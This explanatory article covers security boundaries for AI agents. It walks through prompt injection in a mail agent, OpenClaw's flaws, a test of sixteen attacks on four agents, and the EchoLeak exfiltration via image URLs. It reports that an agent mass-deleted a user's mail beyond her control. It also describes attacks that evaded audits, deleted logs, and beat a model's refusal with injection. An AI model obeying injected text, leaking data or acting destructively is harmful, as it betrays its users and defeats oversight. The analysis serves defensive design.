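# Designing security boundaries between the components of AI agent systems

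## The parts of an agent and what counts as a security boundary

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop to reach a goal. The tools are ordinary software functions that do things like search a mailbox, open a web page or run a program. The harness is an ordinary program that assembles the model's input, runs the tool calls that the model outputs and returns the results. Most agents also have credentials (passwords or access tokens) for the services they use and some memory that lasts between sessions, and many have a place to run code.

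Security engineers ask which parts of a system can reach which others, and what stops a fault in one part from spreading. These questions are harder to answer for agents because their central component takes instructions in plain language and also reads text written by strangers. Designers have to decide where to put barriers between the parts, and whether those barriers must be part of the original design or can be added later with settings and filters.

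### One turn of a mail agent

For example, the owner of a small firm might have an agent look after the firm's mailbox and answer routine questions from suppliers. The agent would have tools to search the mailbox, read messages and send them.

A turn starts with an event, such as the mail server notifying the harness that a supplier's message has arrived. The harness then builds the context, which is all the text the model reads at one step: the developer's instructions, the owner's request, notes from earlier sessions, a description of each tool, and the new message. The model produces either a reply in words or a tool call, which is a short structured text that names a tool and gives its arguments (for example, search the mailbox for "March invoice"). The harness parses the call, runs the search with the mailbox credential, and appends the results to the context. The model then reads the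 whole context again and produces another output. The loop ends when an output contains no call.

The model receives the supplier's message in the same sequence of text as the owner's instructions. Harnesses mark which passages come from the developer, the user or a tool, and developers train models to give some passages more weight than others. But the marks are also text in that sequence, and the weighting is a learned tendency. Each output depends on everything in the context, so a sentence from the supplier can steer the next tool call just as a sentence from the owner can. If the supplier's message asks for recent bank statements to be sent to an outside address, the model may output a tool call that sends them. The harness will run it, since the call looks the same whichever text prompted it. This is prompt injection, in which the model follows text from an untrusted source as if it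 were an instruction from its user or developer.

Training the model to ignore every instruction outside the user's request would break the agent. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise one issue on GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent finds that the issue depends on another and summarises both, which is probably what the user hoped for. Tool documentation also changes an agent's behaviour, and has to. They distinguish these cases from an attack by where the text came from and how far it changes the task. They compare the problem to programs that load extra code while running. Web browsers do this safely on every page by recording where each script came from and confining it, but current agents have no dependable way to do either.

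### Least privilege, mediation and the confused deputy

Much of the vocabulary for this problem is about fifty years old. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles, including least privilege and complete mediation. Least privilege means that every program and every user has only the access the job requires. Complete mediation means that the system checks that every access to every object is authorized. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that this requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, which a mixed context lacks.

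Least privilege is also hard to apply to agents because an agent's job changes with each request. A phone app does a fixed job, so its developer can declare its permissions in advance. In an example from Christodorescu and colleagues, a user asks an agent to comment on a GitLab issue. The agent needs only to access that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary, the agent should lose its permission to write. Some component has to work out the new permissions when the context already contains text from strangers. Wiping the context first would be safe but would discard the work so far. Similarly, the mail agent doesn't need permission to send mail when it looks up an invoice, but a harness that loads every tool at the start of the session grants that permission anyway.

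The harness seems the natural place to enforce complete mediation because it runs every tool call, but this works only if each tool does one clearly defined thing. A tool that runs arbitrary code can reach files and the network without the harness checking each access. When an agent operates a screen, each call is just a click or a keystroke, so rules about calls do little to limit what the agent can do.

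The component that does the checking also has a classical description. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported to the US Air Force on how people with different security clearances could share one computer, on the assumption that some legitimate user would be malicious. The study's answer was the reference monitor, a mechanism that validates every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what its user may do. Anderson attached three conditions to any implementation:

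- nobody can tamper with it;
- the system always invokes it;
- it is small enough for complete analysis and testing.

Anderson then applied the conditions to GCOS III, a Honeywell operating system of the time. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but suspended that check whenever the operating system acted on the program's behalf. The operating system could not itself serve as the monitor, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too large to verify.

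A program can pass every access check and still do harm. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives an example from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Customers could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One customer named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler had permission to write there, though the customer did not, so the operating system allowed the write and the billing data was lost. A confused deputy is a program that has legitimate authority and is led to use it by someone who lacks that authority. The mail agent fits this description closely because it has the owner's access to the mailbox and reads text written by the supplier.

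Hardy traces the error to a change in the compiler's authority. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written, and became wrong when Tymshare gave the compiler the extra licence. Similarly, a mail agent that only summarises may run harmlessly for months, then become a confused deputy when someone adds a send tool, even though the existing code hasn't changed. Tymshare's first repair let the compiler declare which of its two authorities it was using, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that both identify an object and authorise its use. The customer passes the compiler a token for the output file, and can only pass on access that the customer already has.

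### Why a sentence in the prompt is not a boundary

A developer who worries about the bank statements might add "Never send financial documents outside the firm" to the prompt. This instruction will probably make such calls rarer, but the model can still output one, and if it does, the harness will run it. The instruction falls short of Anderson's conditions because the attacker's text enters the same context and can undermine it, no mechanism checks each call against it, and its effect depends on a model far too large to test completely.

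Christodorescu and colleagues argue that a monitor that correctly refuses 99% of unauthorised requests still lets 1% through, and attackers can search systematically for inputs that fall in that 1%. They doubt that anyone can build provable defences on such a monitor. The same objection applies to a second model that screens incoming messages for injections. Both measures reduce the number of successful attacks, and Christodorescu and colleagues regard hardening the model as valuable but rarely sufficient on its own.

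A security boundary, by contrast, is a line between two components that something outside the model enforces, regardless of what the model outputs. It can be as simple as a few lines of harness code that reject any recipient outside the firm's address book, provided that every message passes through them.

### When a control arrives, and what kind it is

Anderson argued that a system had little chance of being made secure by retrofit if its designers had not built security in from the start. This claim conflates when a control is added with what kind of control it is.

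A structural boundary divides the components so that the forbidden path does not exist. A configured control is a setting, rule or filter that forbids a path the structure leaves open. The address-book rule is a configured control. A structural alternative would split the mail agent so that the model that reads incoming messages has no send tool and no way to reach one. Either can be a security boundary, since neither depends on the model's good behaviour. A configured control is more vulnerable to mistakes, because the path reopens if a programmer writes a second route for outgoing mail and forgets to apply the rule there. The distinction can also depend on perspective. A sandbox (an execution environment in which the operating system limits what code can reach) is a structural boundary for the program inside it but a configured control for the administrator who sets it up.

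Either kind can come early or late, and ordinary software has examples of all four combinations.

| | From the start | Added later |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | A phone operating system that gives each app private storage which other apps cannot open | Adobe's PDF reader, which gained a separate, restricted process for displaying documents long after its first release |
| Configured | A document-sharing service where the owner of a file sets who may open it | A spam filter in front of a mail system that still accepts messages from anyone |

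The term "retrofit" covers the whole right-hand column, but Anderson mainly meant the lower half, local patches to operating systems whose structure stayed the same. Two projects from the early 2000s show how much the results of retrofitting can differ.

Administrators commonly use OpenSSH to log in to remote machines. Its server needed superuser powers, meaning full control of the machine, throughout each connection for tasks such as signing with the machine's private key and opening terminals. A bug almost anywhere in the code could therefore give an attacker control of the machine. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, divided the existing program in two. An unprivileged child process handles all network traffic and, until the user has logged in, has access only to an empty directory instead of the file system. A privileged process, called the monitor,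 waits for requests from the child. The child never holds the private key and instead requests signatures from the monitor. Before login, the monitor accepts only a short list of requests in a set order, several of them only once, and terminates if it receives anything else. After login, the child has only that user's powers.

The change modified about 950 of the 44,000 existing lines, or 2%, and added about 3,000 new ones. Afterwards two thirds of the code, counting the outside libraries that OpenSSH uses, ran without special privilege, and login times barely changed. Provos and colleagues then reviewed known flaws and found that the split would have limited the damage from several of them. One was an integer overflow in packet processing that gave attackers superuser access without logging in, and another was an error in the channel code that gave logged-in users the same access. A third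 was a bug in zlib, a compression library from another project, which no audit of OpenSSH's own source could have found. The split also limits the damage from two more recently discovered flaws, in the handling of Kerberos tickets and of challenge-response logins.

This is the designers' own assessment, and their estimate that two thirds of future bugs would yield no extra privilege assumes that bugs are spread evenly through the code. An attacker who compromises the child process can still open network connections from the machine. For some time, administrators could also turn privilege separation off. One OpenSSH README describes it as enabled by default and points to the option that controls it, while the README in a later version describes it as mandatory.

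The Linux kernel's developers wanted administrators to be able to plug in different access policies, so they inserted authorization hooks into the existing source by hand, each one a call to the current policy before a sensitive operation. The hooks were spread throughout the kernel code instead of sitting at a single gate, which made it impractical to confirm by reading that every operation had one. Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger (2002), in *Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement*, checked the placement with a tool that analyses source code without running it. They found potential vulnerabilities and demonstrated that an attacker could exploit one of them. The kernel looked up a file, checked permission, and then looked the file up again before locking it, so a program could substitute another file in between. A kernel without the new framework did not have this flaw,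 because its own check came after the second lookup. The developers fixed the flaw in later releases, and many Linux systems still use the framework to enforce their access rules. But the hooks did not provide complete mediation when they were first added, and showing this took a specialised analysis that also produced many false alarms.

Both controls were retrofits, so timing cannot explain the difference. The consequences of an oversight seem to explain it better. If the OpenSSH developers had overlooked an operation that needed privilege, the child would have failed to perform it and somebody would have complained. When kernel developers overlooked a check, everything kept working. Saltzer and Schroeder had recommended basing access on permission instead of exclusion because a mistake in a mechanism that grants permission tends to refuse access, which people notice quickly, while a mistake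 in one that excludes tends to allow access, which may go unnoticed.

OpenSSH is an imperfect guide to agents. Its monitor can check requests because they are few and each has a fixed place in the login sequence, but the mail agent's call to send a message is well formed whether the owner or the supplier prompted it. Splitting the agent in a similar way would keep the mailbox password away from the model, but would not by itself stop the model's output from misusing the mailbox.

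### Where a boundary can lie

*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the literature on agents up to June 2026 and sorts it by five boundaries. In the mail agent, these boundaries are as follows.

- The user-agent boundary separates what the user writes from the instructions that rank above it. The owner may set tasks, but should not be able to rewrite the developer's rules by typing.
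- The agent-tool boundary separates the model from the tools, including their descriptions and results. A mail-search service that slips instructions into its own output violates it.
- The agent-execution boundary lies between the model's output and its effects. Here a message leaves the firm, or generated code starts to run.
- The agent-agent boundary matters once a second agent, perhaps one that pays invoices, receives messages from the mail agent. It should treat them as contributions to check and not as orders.
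- The system-environment boundary separates the whole system from outside content such as web pages, documents and mail, and also from stored memories. The supplier's message comes in here.

Jing and colleagues give each interface a contract that specifies what trust, authority, capability and state may cross it. A violation occurs only when something crosses with more of these than the contract allows. They assign each failure to the first boundary it violates and count everything after that as propagation. The forged request for bank statements is therefore a system-environment failure that propagates to execution.

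That rule identifies where an attack began, though the answer can be disputed. The supplier's message reaches the model as the output of a mail tool, so the same attack could be classified as agent-tool, and Jing and colleagues acknowledge that the classification takes judgement. The rule also doesn't determine where to put the control. For a mail agent, the system-environment boundary is the hardest of the five to enforce, because the agent's purpose is to read what strangers send. The agent-execution boundary is easier, because ordinary code can check a recipient's address before the agent sends anything. Some designs do work nearer the source, such as CaMeL, which keeps untrusted data out of the agent's plan.

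### Two quick tests of placement

Practitioners have shorter methods. In June 2025 the software developer Simon Willison described a "lethal trifecta" of capabilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An agent with all three can leak data to anyone whose text it reads. The mail agent has all three from the start, because the mailbox is private, the incoming messages are untrusted, and the send tool can send data out. Removing the send tool may not prevent leaks. If the program that displays the agent's answers loads images from web addresses in them, the image requests can carry data out.

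Meta's Agents Rule of Two, from October 2025, sets a design limit based on a similar list. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, or it can change state or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should not run without supervision, such as a person's approval. Meta's test is wider than Willison's because it also counts changing state. For example, a mail agent that can delete messages but cannot send anything fails only Meta's test.

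The owner of the small firm could satisfy the Rule of Two in several ways, each with a drawback. The agent could write drafts and leave the sending to a person, which gives up most of the automation. It could read only messages from a list of known senders, but this protection fails if somebody takes over a supplier's account or a trusted colleague forwards a hostile message. Or it could work from a separate enquiries address with no access to the firm's archive, but then it could not look up the invoice a supplier is asking about. Willison has objected that an agent with this last combination, untrusted input and the power to act but no private data, can still do damage. He seems right, because an agent at the enquiries address could still promise a refund in the firm's name.

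Both tests count an agent's capabilities, but they don't cover what prevents it from gaining the missing ones. If a setting disables the drafts-only agent's send tool, anyone who can change that setting can restore the full combination.

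## OpenClaw and three alternatives: optional settings, a rewrite, a small core and a wrapper

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people install on their own computers, and most of its protections are settings. Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025. According to Xakep's *ИИ-агент или угроза?* (2026), he says he had an AI write the code in weeks, with little testing or thought for security. Users message it through WhatsApp, Telegram, Signal and similar apps, and it can read their mail, browse the web, and run commands and scheduled jobs. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 it was the sixth most-starred project on GitHub.

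Within four months of OpenClaw's release, other developers had published agents that do similar work but put the security boundaries elsewhere. IronClaw is a rewrite focused mainly on security, Nanobot keeps its core small, and NemoClaw wraps an unmodified OpenClaw in a restricted environment. NanoClaw, whose author openly criticizes OpenClaw, gives each agent its own container. Their similarity allows a rough comparison of where a boundary can go and what each placement stops.

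### Everything under the user's account

OpenClaw's harness is a server program called the gateway, which runs on the user's machine and receives messages from messaging apps. The agent's memory is a set of text files and a small database on that machine's disk. Users can extend the agent with skills, which are written instructions for a kind of task, sometimes bundled with programs. The model chooses which tools to run as it works, so the same skill can lead to different tool calls at different times, and nobody can tell from a skill's text exactly what access it needs.

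Pirch and colleagues observe that many agents of this type run the model, tools, memory and file access in one trust domain. In OpenClaw's default setup, that domain has the permissions of the user's account. If the mail agent from the earlier example ran on OpenClaw, a tool call steered by a supplier's message could reach the firm's accounts folder and OpenClaw's configuration as well as the mailbox.

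OpenClaw offers several optional controls. Allowlists restrict who may message the agent and which commands it may run. Approval prompts hold a command until the user agrees, and an audit command checks the installation for risky settings. A sandbox runs the tools in a container (an environment with its own files and network settings that shares the host's operating-system kernel). According to OpenClaw's *Configuration — agent sandboxing*, the sandbox is off by default. If a user switches it on, the defaults listed there give the container no network access, read-only system files and no view of the agent's normal workspace. In a guide from June 2026, OpenClaw adds that the gateway stays on the host even when the sandbox is on, and that the sandbox is "not a perfect security boundary".

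### Why the maintainers leave the controls optional

OpenClaw's *Security trust model* states the assumptions behind these defaults. Each gateway has one trust boundary, which contains a single operator or a team whose members trust each other. Everyone who can message an agent with tools shares that agent's authority. People who don't trust each other need separate gateways, ideally under separate operating-system accounts or on separate machines. OpenClaw therefore has a structural boundary, but it surrounds the whole installation, and the operator has to create it by setting up a second gateway.

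Barriers inside a gateway matter less under this model. By default the agent runs commands on the host without asking, which the maintainers call "intentional UX" for a single trusted operator. They describe the approval prompts as guardrails for the operator's intentions. A prompt can tie an approval to one exact request, but it can't cover every way an approved program might load more code. For a strong boundary, the maintainers recommend the sandbox and a separate host.

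Stricter defaults would also make OpenClaw less useful. Shea-Blymyer, a researcher, told Fortune (2026) that more access makes such systems more interesting and more dangerous. He added that most average users probably don't fully understand the security problems, even though OpenClaw's documentation tries to keep them alert. This weakens the case for leaving the choice to users, because people who don't understand the risk have no reason to look for the setting.

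The trust model also determines which bug reports the maintainers accept. They close a report without action if it shows only a prompt injection that doesn't bypass a policy, authentication or the sandbox. This is consistent, since a vulnerability has to cross a boundary that the project claims to enforce. But when the sandbox is off, an injection may have nothing to bypass. The supplier in the mail example can't message the agent directly, but the agent reads the supplier's text, which can steer it while it acts with the owner's full authority. The maintainers advise operators to assume that somebody can manipulate the model and to limit the damage, but the default settings do little to limit it.

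The trusted group has also grown. In May 2026 OpenClaw's guidance covered a single user with a personal assistant, and by July it also covered teams and group chats. By default, an agent outside the sandbox can read, search and message every session on its gateway, including other people's transcripts. This is harmless for a single user, but in the small firm it would let an employee's agent read the owner's questions about salaries. The operator can narrow this access. Sandboxing the owner's session would not be enough, because although a sandboxed session can't look into unrelated sessions, agents outside the sandbox can still read its transcript.

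### The record of vulnerabilities

By late April 2026, OpenClaw had more than 100 entries in CVE, the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. Pirch and colleagues count 5 critical and 41 high-severity ones among them. The total is high partly because the code is open and the project is famous, so many people were looking for flaws. The individual flaws are more informative than the total, and several of the best documented concern the entrance to the gateway.

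Soon after OpenClaw became popular, Jamieson O'Reilly of the security firm Dvuln examined a few dozen installations reachable from the internet and found eight with no protection. Xakep traces the problem to reverse proxies, programs that receive outside traffic and pass it on to a server. The gateway trusted connections that appeared to be local, so it treated every visitor who came through a misconfigured proxy as the owner. A visitor could use an open control panel to read stored keys and old conversations and to run commands. One installation exposed what a visitor needed to take over its owner's Signal account.

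Attackers could also get in through web pages, because the user's browser runs on the same machine as the gateway. In late January 2026 the project fixed a flaw, found by researchers at DepthFirst, that let a malicious page steal the gateway's access token after one click. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* reported no confirmed widespread exploitation. According to flyingpenguin's *OpenClaw Threat*, a polemical blog post, the gateway hadn't checked which site the connection came from, and an attacker with the token could turn off the sandbox and the confirmation prompts in the settings, without having to defeat either.

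A month later the security firm Oasis found that a malicious web page could also guess the gateway's password by rapidly trying many. By default the gateway accepted connections only from its own machine, which gave no protection against a page open in a browser on that machine. TechRadar's *OpenClaw has yet another major security flaw* reports that the project released a fix within 24 hours.

Other flaws affected separations inside the gateway. OpenClaw let the agent change parts of its own configuration and used an incomplete list of forbidden changes to block the dangerous ones. OSV, a public database of vulnerabilities, records that version 2026.4.23 replaced this with a short list of permitted changes and rejects everything else. Saltzer and Schroeder had recommended this approach of specifying what is permitted rather than what is forbidden. The advisory rates the flaw as high-severity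 on the grounds that the model is not a trusted party and that the check on configuration changes is the boundary between model and operator. However, the check covers only requests that go through the gateway, so it would not by itself stop an agent that can run commands on the host from editing the configuration file on disk.

An advisory list at GitLab describes a flaw in how the gateway stored messages sent from one session to another. The gateway saved them as if the user had typed them, with no provenance label (a record of where the text came from), so the receiving agent could mistake another agent's words for its user's instructions.

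Other vulnerabilities involved credentials. GCVE (2026), another vulnerability database, describes a fallback in versions before 2026.2.22 that reused the gateway's access token to disguise the owner's identity in prompts. Anyone who saw those prompts at the model provider could recover the token. OSV's *CVE-2026-59261* (2026) covers versions before 2026.5.28, in which a file in the agent's workspace could override the credentials for model providers. In both cases, a less trusted part of the system shared something with a more trusted part, without a designed boundary between them.

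OpenClaw can also cause harm without any flaw of this kind. In February 2026 the scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious skills from third parties. Krebs on Security (2026) recounts how an OpenClaw agent began mass-deleting emails from the inbox of Meta's director of AI safety, who couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. No attacker was involved. The agent had permission to delete mail, and evidently no control outside the model limited how much it could delete.

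### The defaults in version 2.0

ETV Bharat's *OpenClaw 2.0 Released As The Open-Source AI Assistant's Biggest Update Yet* (2026) reports that the project shipped 106 updates in 230 days. The project then spent almost seven weeks reworking its foundations before releasing OpenClaw 2.0 on 31 August 2026. The rework was an opportunity for the maintainers to change where the boundaries lie.

According to Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (2026), the new version's setup program stops a network installation that would expose OpenClaw without authentication, which was possible before. A later release made the Linux installer refuse an unsafe administrator setup before writing any credentials. Both changes make it harder to create a dangerous configuration by accident. But the division between the components has changed little. On 8 September, after the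 release of 2.0, the project's documentation still listed the sandbox as off by default and commands on the host as allowed without approval.

Protecting stored credentials is also optional. As of May 2026, OpenClaw's guide to secrets says that users can keep passwords and keys as plain text in configuration files, and that an agent can read them if its tools reach those files. Users can instead replace a credential with a reference, which the gateway resolves in memory at start-up. The guide warns that these references do not isolate one process from another. An agent with file tools can still find any plain-text copy left in a backup or an old configuration file. The guide recommends isolating credentials that the references don't support by using the operating system, a container or a credential proxy, which holds the secret outside the agent's reach.

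This guide predates version 2.0, so it doesn't show how the new version stores credentials. Help Net Security reports that 2.0 keeps an unencrypted snapshot of part of a transcript in the browser profile to speed up loading. The snapshot is a conversation record, not a credential store, although people sometimes type passwords into conversations.

Version 2.0 also adds shared cloud sessions, in which an owner decides who may read, suggest changes or take part. The project describes these as conveniences, not a security boundary. It considers 2.0 ready for a single operator or team, but not for a product that serves separate customers.

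### NanoClaw's argument for one container per agent

In *Don't trust AI agents*, Cohen (2026) argues that developers should treat every agent as potentially malicious. In his view, no improvement to allowlists or permission checks is enough, because a compromised agent can get around checks inside the application. The essay also promotes NanoClaw, a competitor to OpenClaw that Cohen wrote.

NanoClaw starts a fresh container each time it invokes an agent and destroys it afterwards. The agent runs as an ordinary user and sees only the directories the owner has shared. A personal assistant and a work agent have separate files and histories, so neither can open the other's data, whatever instructions it reads. The host application's code is read-only from inside the container, so an agent can't leave a modified version behind. NanoClaw also has a list of sensitive folders, such as those that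 hold login keys, that can't be shared with any container. Cohen intends this list only to catch the owner's mistakes, and keeps it where the agent can't edit it.

He also objects to OpenClaw's size. By his count it has about 400,000 lines of code and NanoClaw about 3,000, which a competent developer could read in an afternoon. A large program still loads code for services that the user never enabled, and an attacker may be able to reach it. His objection is close to Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be small enough to analyse completely. But NanoClaw relies on Anthropic's Agent SDK, a larger, ready-made harness, for managing sessions, compressing memory and much else, so someone who has read all 3,000 lines still has to trust the SDK.

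Cohen claims that most OpenClaw users never turn the sandbox on, but gives no figures. He also writes that all agents share one container when the sandbox is on. The configuration page from September lists one container per agent as the default, with a shared container as an option, so either the default has changed since February or his description was wrong.

Cohen's claim that an agent cannot escape its container regardless of configuration is too strong. A container shares the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw can let the agent escape, and an owner who mounts the wrong folder gives the agent access to it. More importantly, a container would not stop the mail agent from misusing the mailbox and the send tool, since it has legitimate access to both. Cohen accepts that an agent with access to personal data is inherently high-risk and claims only to reduce how much trust it requires.

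### Comparing an agent with an operating system

Pirch and colleagues offer a more systematic way to find the missing boundaries. They note that operating systems also run programs for users who can't be fully trusted, and must keep those programs apart. They compare the language model to the user, because an attacker can deceive either one and the system must still remain secure. The harness corresponds to the kernel, which decides what may reach the machine's resources.

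| Part of the agent | Counterpart in an operating system | Common role |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | User | Untrusted actor |
| Harness | Kernel | Mediator of access |
| Tools | System calls | Interface to functions |
| Skills | Programs | Unit that runs |
| Context | Memory | Temporary storage |
| Files | Disk storage | Lasting storage |
| Gateway | Network | Communication |
| Scheduled jobs | Scheduler | Planning of what runs when |

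An operating system gives each running program its own memory, which other programs can't read. None of the four agents that Pirch and colleagues studied has an equivalent. Each agent puts the results of all its tools into one context, where the output of a faulty or malicious tool can influence the next call. The researchers suggest giving each tool call its own context, with only the data it needs and explicit channels for input and output.

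Almost every program that reads a file on a Unix-like system does so through the same system call, so the kernel can check access in one place. Agents have no such narrow interface. Different skills may read files with different utilities, and a malicious skill may even replace a trusted tool with its own version. The agent then runs that version as if it were the trusted tool, which makes the agent a confused deputy. The researchers recommend that the harness fix the set of tools in advance and check the arguments of each call. They also recommend that skills declare their permissions, as phone apps do, though they expect users to tire of approving requests and grant too many permissions.

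The analogy with operating systems fails where data and instructions mix. An operating system can mark a region of memory as data and refuse to execute anything in it, but no part of a model's context has this protection. Pirch and colleagues therefore place enforcement outside the model. The analogy also has no separate role for the people the agent serves. An operating system records which user started a program and limits the program accordingly, but an OpenClaw agent acts with the same authority for everyone who can message it.

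### Sixteen attacks on four agents

To test the comparison, Pirch and colleagues sorted OpenClaw-style agents into four designs and took the project with the most GitHub stars from each.

- OpenClaw represents agents that aim for broad features and ease of use.
- IronClaw represents agents with security as a primary goal. Its core is in Rust, a language that prevents common memory errors. It runs many of its tools in WebAssembly, a format that confines a program, and limits them to a list of approved web addresses.
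- Nanobot represents minimal agents, with a core loop of under 6,000 lines. Its sandbox works only on Linux and is off by default, so that the same setup also runs on Windows and macOS.
- NemoClaw, from the chip maker Nvidia, represents wrappers. It runs OpenClaw inside a container, restricts which files the agent can change, filters its network connections and keeps credentials out of its direct reach.

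The researchers installed each agent in its own virtual machine and saved a snapshot of the clean installation. They restored the snapshot before every test so that no attack could benefit from an earlier one. Each attack came through either a message from an account allowed to talk to the agent or a malicious skill.

An agent's own account of its actions is poor evidence, and an agent may undo an action before anyone looks. The researchers therefore used eBPF, a Linux facility for observing events inside the kernel, to record actions such as a write to a protected file. They also monitored any processes and containers that the agent started. They ran each attack up to three times and counted it as successful if any attempt worked. The main model was Qwen3.5-122B, whose weights are public. They used the recommended default settings wherever possible, and switched on Nanobot's sandbox because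 Nanobot's documentation recommends it.

The results below give the number of successful attacks out of those that applied. An attack did not apply if the agent lacked the relevant feature or some other constraint made the attack meaningless.

| Target | What the attacks tried to do | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool interface | Have the agent run a command planted in a file; download and run extra code | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
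| Isolation between users, skills and memory | Read or alter another user's data; list other users; read another skill's files; overwrite memory | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Host and configuration | Overwrite the agent's code; extract its system prompt; read environment variables or stored credentials; change its configuration | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Network | Message a stranger; fetch any web address | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
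| Logs | Delete log entries; evade the security audit | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| Total | | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

Two attacks succeeded against all four agents. One read another user's data. The other sent a message to an outsider, even though the agents' architecture is based on the assumption that they only reply to messages.

OpenClaw's result reflects its default settings, which leave the sandbox off. But Pirch and colleagues also found gaps between its documentation and its code. For example, the security audit recognised a risky type of function call only when the programmer laid it out in one particular way.

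IronClaw and Nanobot each had seven failures, but IronClaw had fewer features to attack, so its failure rate was slightly higher (58% of applicable attacks, against 47% for Nanobot). A difference of one or two attacks could come from small mistakes, so this doesn't show that a small core is safer than a security-focused rewrite. Pirch and colleagues blame a minor mistake for the one host attack that worked on IronClaw. They also caution that moving code out of the core helps only if the code then runs with less authority.

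Nanobot had its sandbox switched on when it achieved its perfect record on the host group, so an optional control can work well when someone uses it. Nanobot might have done much worse with its actual default settings. Pirch and colleagues did not report a test of OpenClaw with its own sandbox on, which would have most directly compared a missing control with an unused one.

### What the wrapper could not separate

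NemoClaw stopped four of the five attacks on the host and configuration. The agent could not overwrite its own code, read secrets from the environment, collect credentials from the home folder or change its configuration. It also could not fetch arbitrary web addresses. NemoClaw is a structural retrofit because Nvidia added these protections without changing OpenClaw. But all five attacks between users, skills and memory succeeded, just as they did against plain OpenClaw.

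This pattern arises because NemoClaw's container separates OpenClaw from the rest of the machine but keeps every session, every skill and the memory together inside. When a skill overwrites the memory file, the wrapper detects OpenClaw changing a file that OpenClaw must be able to change. The wrapper can't identify which skill or person the change serves, because OpenClaw doesn't keep skills or people separate from one another.

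Outgoing messages probably escape for a similar reason. The agent needs Telegram to do its job, so a filter on network destinations has to allow that connection. The recipient is specified inside the permitted traffic, so stopping a message would require checking which account it is going to. Pirch and colleagues recommend that agents add filters at this level.

OpenSSH's developers instead divided their program internally, which required changes to its code. A wrapper avoids such changes, so it can keep up with a fast-moving project, but it can only enforce distinctions that are visible from outside the program. An operator could run one wrapped OpenClaw for each person, as the maintainers already recommend in their trust model for users who don't trust each other. That would protect the owner's data from the employee, but a malicious skill could still rewrite the memory of the agent that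 runs it.

### How much the comparison supports

OpenClaw's maintainers could reasonably dispute the score of 16 out of 16. In eleven of the attacks, the attacker has permission to message the agent. Under the project's trust model, this person shares the agent's authority, so several of these findings would probably count as intended behaviour. Attacks between users also matter little to an owner who is the only person talking to the agent. In reply to a related point, Pirch and colleagues say that a system should be secure by default and not depend on its user's expertise. The supplier's message can also prompt the same tool calls, even though the supplier has no permission to talk to the agent. But most of the tests gave the agent direct instructions, so they don't measure how often text hidden in an incoming email would achieve the same result.

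The study covers only one system per design, so its results can't separate the merits of a design from the quality of its implementation. Every attack also counts equally, although overwriting the agent's code does far more damage than extracting its system prompt. The researchers tried only direct attacks, so a failed attack doesn't show that the target is safe from a longer chain of steps.

The OpenClaw version in the study, 2026.4.15, came out shortly before the stricter check on configuration changes and well before 2.0. That check may have closed one way to change the configuration. The sandbox is still off by default, so the conditions that allowed the other host attacks appear to remain.

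The choice of model considerably affected how many attacks on OpenClaw succeeded. Pirch and colleagues repeated the attacks on OpenClaw and IronClaw with three other models. Without changes to the prompts, 9 of the 16 attacks on OpenClaw succeeded with Gemini-2.5-flash, 11 with Gemini-2.5-pro and 5 with GPT-5.5. Of the 12 attacks on IronClaw, 7 succeeded with Gemini-2.5-flash, 7 with Gemini-2.5-pro (one of which needed a reworded prompt) and 6 with GPT-5.5. On these numbers, OpenClaw with GPT-5.5 looks safer than IronClaw with any of the three models.

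But the researchers attribute OpenClaw's lower counts largely to models refusing, and because of their budget they didn't adapt the prompts for OpenClaw, as a more persistent attacker would. When Gemini-2.5-pro refused to reveal another user's secret in IronClaw, a simple injection overcame the refusal. GPT-5.5 resisted longer, but it still retrieved the secret and left only the full text out of its answer. By contrast, the five attacks that IronClaw blocked with the original model also failed with each of the other three models.

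## Microsoft 365 Copilot: filters placed around a shared context

Microsoft 365 Copilot is a commercial assistant for office work. When an employee asks it a question, it searches the mail, files, internal websites and chat history that the employee can open, puts the relevant passages into the model's context and writes an answer from them. Only people inside the organisation can use Copilot, but anyone can send them mail, so a stranger's message and a confidential contract may end up in the same context. Microsoft left this material mixed together and put filters before and after it, much as NemoClaw put its controls around OpenClaw without separating what was inside.

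*Trust No AI* (2024) describes an early warning from February 2024, a flaw that let a phishing email make Copilot search the user's inbox and hide what it found in a clickable link, using invisible characters. The attacker received the data only if the user clicked the link. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at the security firm Aim found an attack that needed no click. They reported it to Microsoft and, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), published the details only after the flaw was fixed. It became public in June 2025 as EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

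The attacker sent the employee an email, which the employee didn't have to open. When the employee later asked Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email, the model followed the email's instructions. It picked sensitive information from its context and wrote it into the address of an image in its answer. The browser then requested the image, and the request carried the information out. Anything in the context could leak this way, including the chat history and any document Copilot had retrieved.

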